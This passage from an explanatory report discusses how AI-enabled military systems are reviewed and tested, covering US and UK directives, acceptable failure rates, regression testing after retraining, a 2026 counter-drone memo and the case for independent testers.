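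US law separately requires major weapon programmes to undergo operational tests, with typical users in realistic conditions, before full-scale production. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests and reports to Congress and the defence secretary. The office's Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems in the programmes it oversees.

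A tool that only suggests plans to a commander would normally fall outside Directive 3000.09, because it is not a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software chain that leads to an attack should count as a weapon system. That would bring planning tools under review, which matters because a commander with only seconds to decide may accept whatever the software proposes. But a broad definition could also subject ordinary mapping or logistics software to a weapons review, so the rule would have to specify how closely a tool must be linked to an attack to require review.

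For now, planning tools depend more on general AI policy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's watchdog, describes six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon adopted in a 2021 memorandum. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, points out that this is a memo, not a department instruction. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

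The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Part 1 is a directive that the ministry's own organisations must follow, and it covers planning tools as well as weapons. In 2021, NATO members agreed principles of responsible use for AI, which include testing a system throughout its life. These principles are political commitments, and each country still approves its own weapons.

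| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapons with autonomous functions | Binding on the Defense Department |
| US testing law and Manual 5000.101 | Major weapon programmes and others under the test office's oversight | Binding |
| NSPM-11 | AI in US national-security agencies | Presidential order to those agencies |
| Pentagon tenets of 2021 | All of the department's AI | Guidance |
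| UK JSP 936, Part 1 | All UK defence AI | Binding within the ministry |
| NATO principles | Members' defence AI | Political commitment |
| Qualification process, Nagy's proposal, RAND's assessment | Learned policies and planning tools | Research and advice |

### Who sets the acceptable failure rate

None of these documents sets a single maximum failure rate for learned policies. White House definitions describe robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, but someone still has to choose the level and the circumstances. Engineers can estimate how often a policy fails, but commanders and senior officials have to decide how much risk to accept, given the value of the mission and the alternatives. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, classifies hazards by severity and probability and requires acceptance by a more senior official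 for greater risks.

Suppose an official will accept no more than a 5 per cent chance that a policy attacks friendly forces at any time during 500 missions. The highest acceptable rate per mission, $p$, follows from

$$1-(1-p)^{500} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0001$$

By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 varied runs without such an attack. If the first approval covers only five missions, the rate only has to be below about 1 in 100, which takes 300 such runs to show. A small initial deployment is therefore much easier to justify, but the official needs new evidence before extending it.

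The official should set the limit before testing begins. Otherwise, developers who see two failures in 1,000 runs may argue that two was always acceptable. An average limit is not enough if an enemy can create the dangerous situation, so the requirement should also set a separate limit for conditions such as jamming.

### Testing again after retraining

Retraining changes the network's parameters and so produces a new policy. Senczyszyn and colleagues report that additional training improved the drone's performance in wind, but they do not report whether it still succeeded every time without wind. Its performance in still air may have worsened, as the firefighting coordinator's apparently did when training moved from Palisades to the Pyrenees.

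Developers can keep a fixed set of scenarios, including every one in which they have found a failure, and run each new version of the policy through all of them. Software engineers call this regression testing. It is good at detecting old faults that have returned, but the results become misleading if the team keeps retraining until a version passes.

For example, suppose a policy must complete 20 runs without a failure, and each version has a true success rate of 90 per cent. One version has a 12 per cent chance of passing ($0.9^{20}$). If the team tests ten independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is 73 per cent, although none is better than the others. The same problem can arise at stage 6 of the qualification process, when testers compare several algorithms and select the best result. The final version therefore needs a separate test in scenarios that the developers have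 not used.

A US memo on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide when to test again. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version followed in November.

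This rule makes sense for a radar that another service has already reviewed, but nobody can know whether retraining a policy has created a new risk until someone tests it. A cautious reading would treat any change to the network's parameters as material. Testers could first run the old and new versions through the same simulated scenarios, which takes far less time than a full review. The new version would need the full review if it behaved differently in dangerous situations. Otherwise, testers would still need to check the situations that the retraining was meant to improve.

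A policy that keeps learning during operations would change after it was approved. The simplest solution is to fix its parameters before deployment and use operational data to train the next version, which then goes through its own testing.

### Faster fielding and independent testing

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also leads to deaths. If troops are under drone attack, an imperfect defence may protect them better than one still awaiting approval. In his memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The memo also allows temporary or conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and it requires officials to use relevant results from other services. Long tests can also become outdated if enemy tactics change, and no simulator can fully replace data from real operations.

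Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon's planned command for drones and other autonomous systems is to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Operators in such a command would know how they intend to use a system, which could make their tests more realistic. But the command would have to judge whether systems were ready while under pressure to field them quickly.

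The best argument for independent testers is that developers have a conflict of interest. Developers choose the simulator, the opponents and the results they publish, and even an honest team may not look hard for a reason to delay its own product. Independent testers can train new opponents against the policy and report failures to someone outside the programme. This is more important for learned policies because every aircraft with the same network may have the same weakness. An enemy who finds it could exploit it across the whole fleet, whereas a pilot's bad habit affects only one aircraft. A serious accident could also force commanders to ground every aircraft, which would take more time than skipping the independent tests had saved.

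The Pentagon's capacity for such work has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The Pentagon argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save money. The division that promotes responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the department's 64 planned responsible-AI efforts were still incomplete. Owen Daniels, a Georgetown University researcher, told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. He argues that good testing also helps operators understand a system's limits.

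Fast approval is easiest to justify when a system is defensive, the threat is immediate and a malfunction would do little harm. It is harder to justify for a learned policy that can attack people, because a short test cannot show that catastrophic failures are rare. Temporary approval could still be reasonable if it covered only the tested conditions and a small number of missions while independent testing continued. It would also have to expire automatically whenever the developers retrained the policy, so that nobody could use a new version based on tests of an old one.
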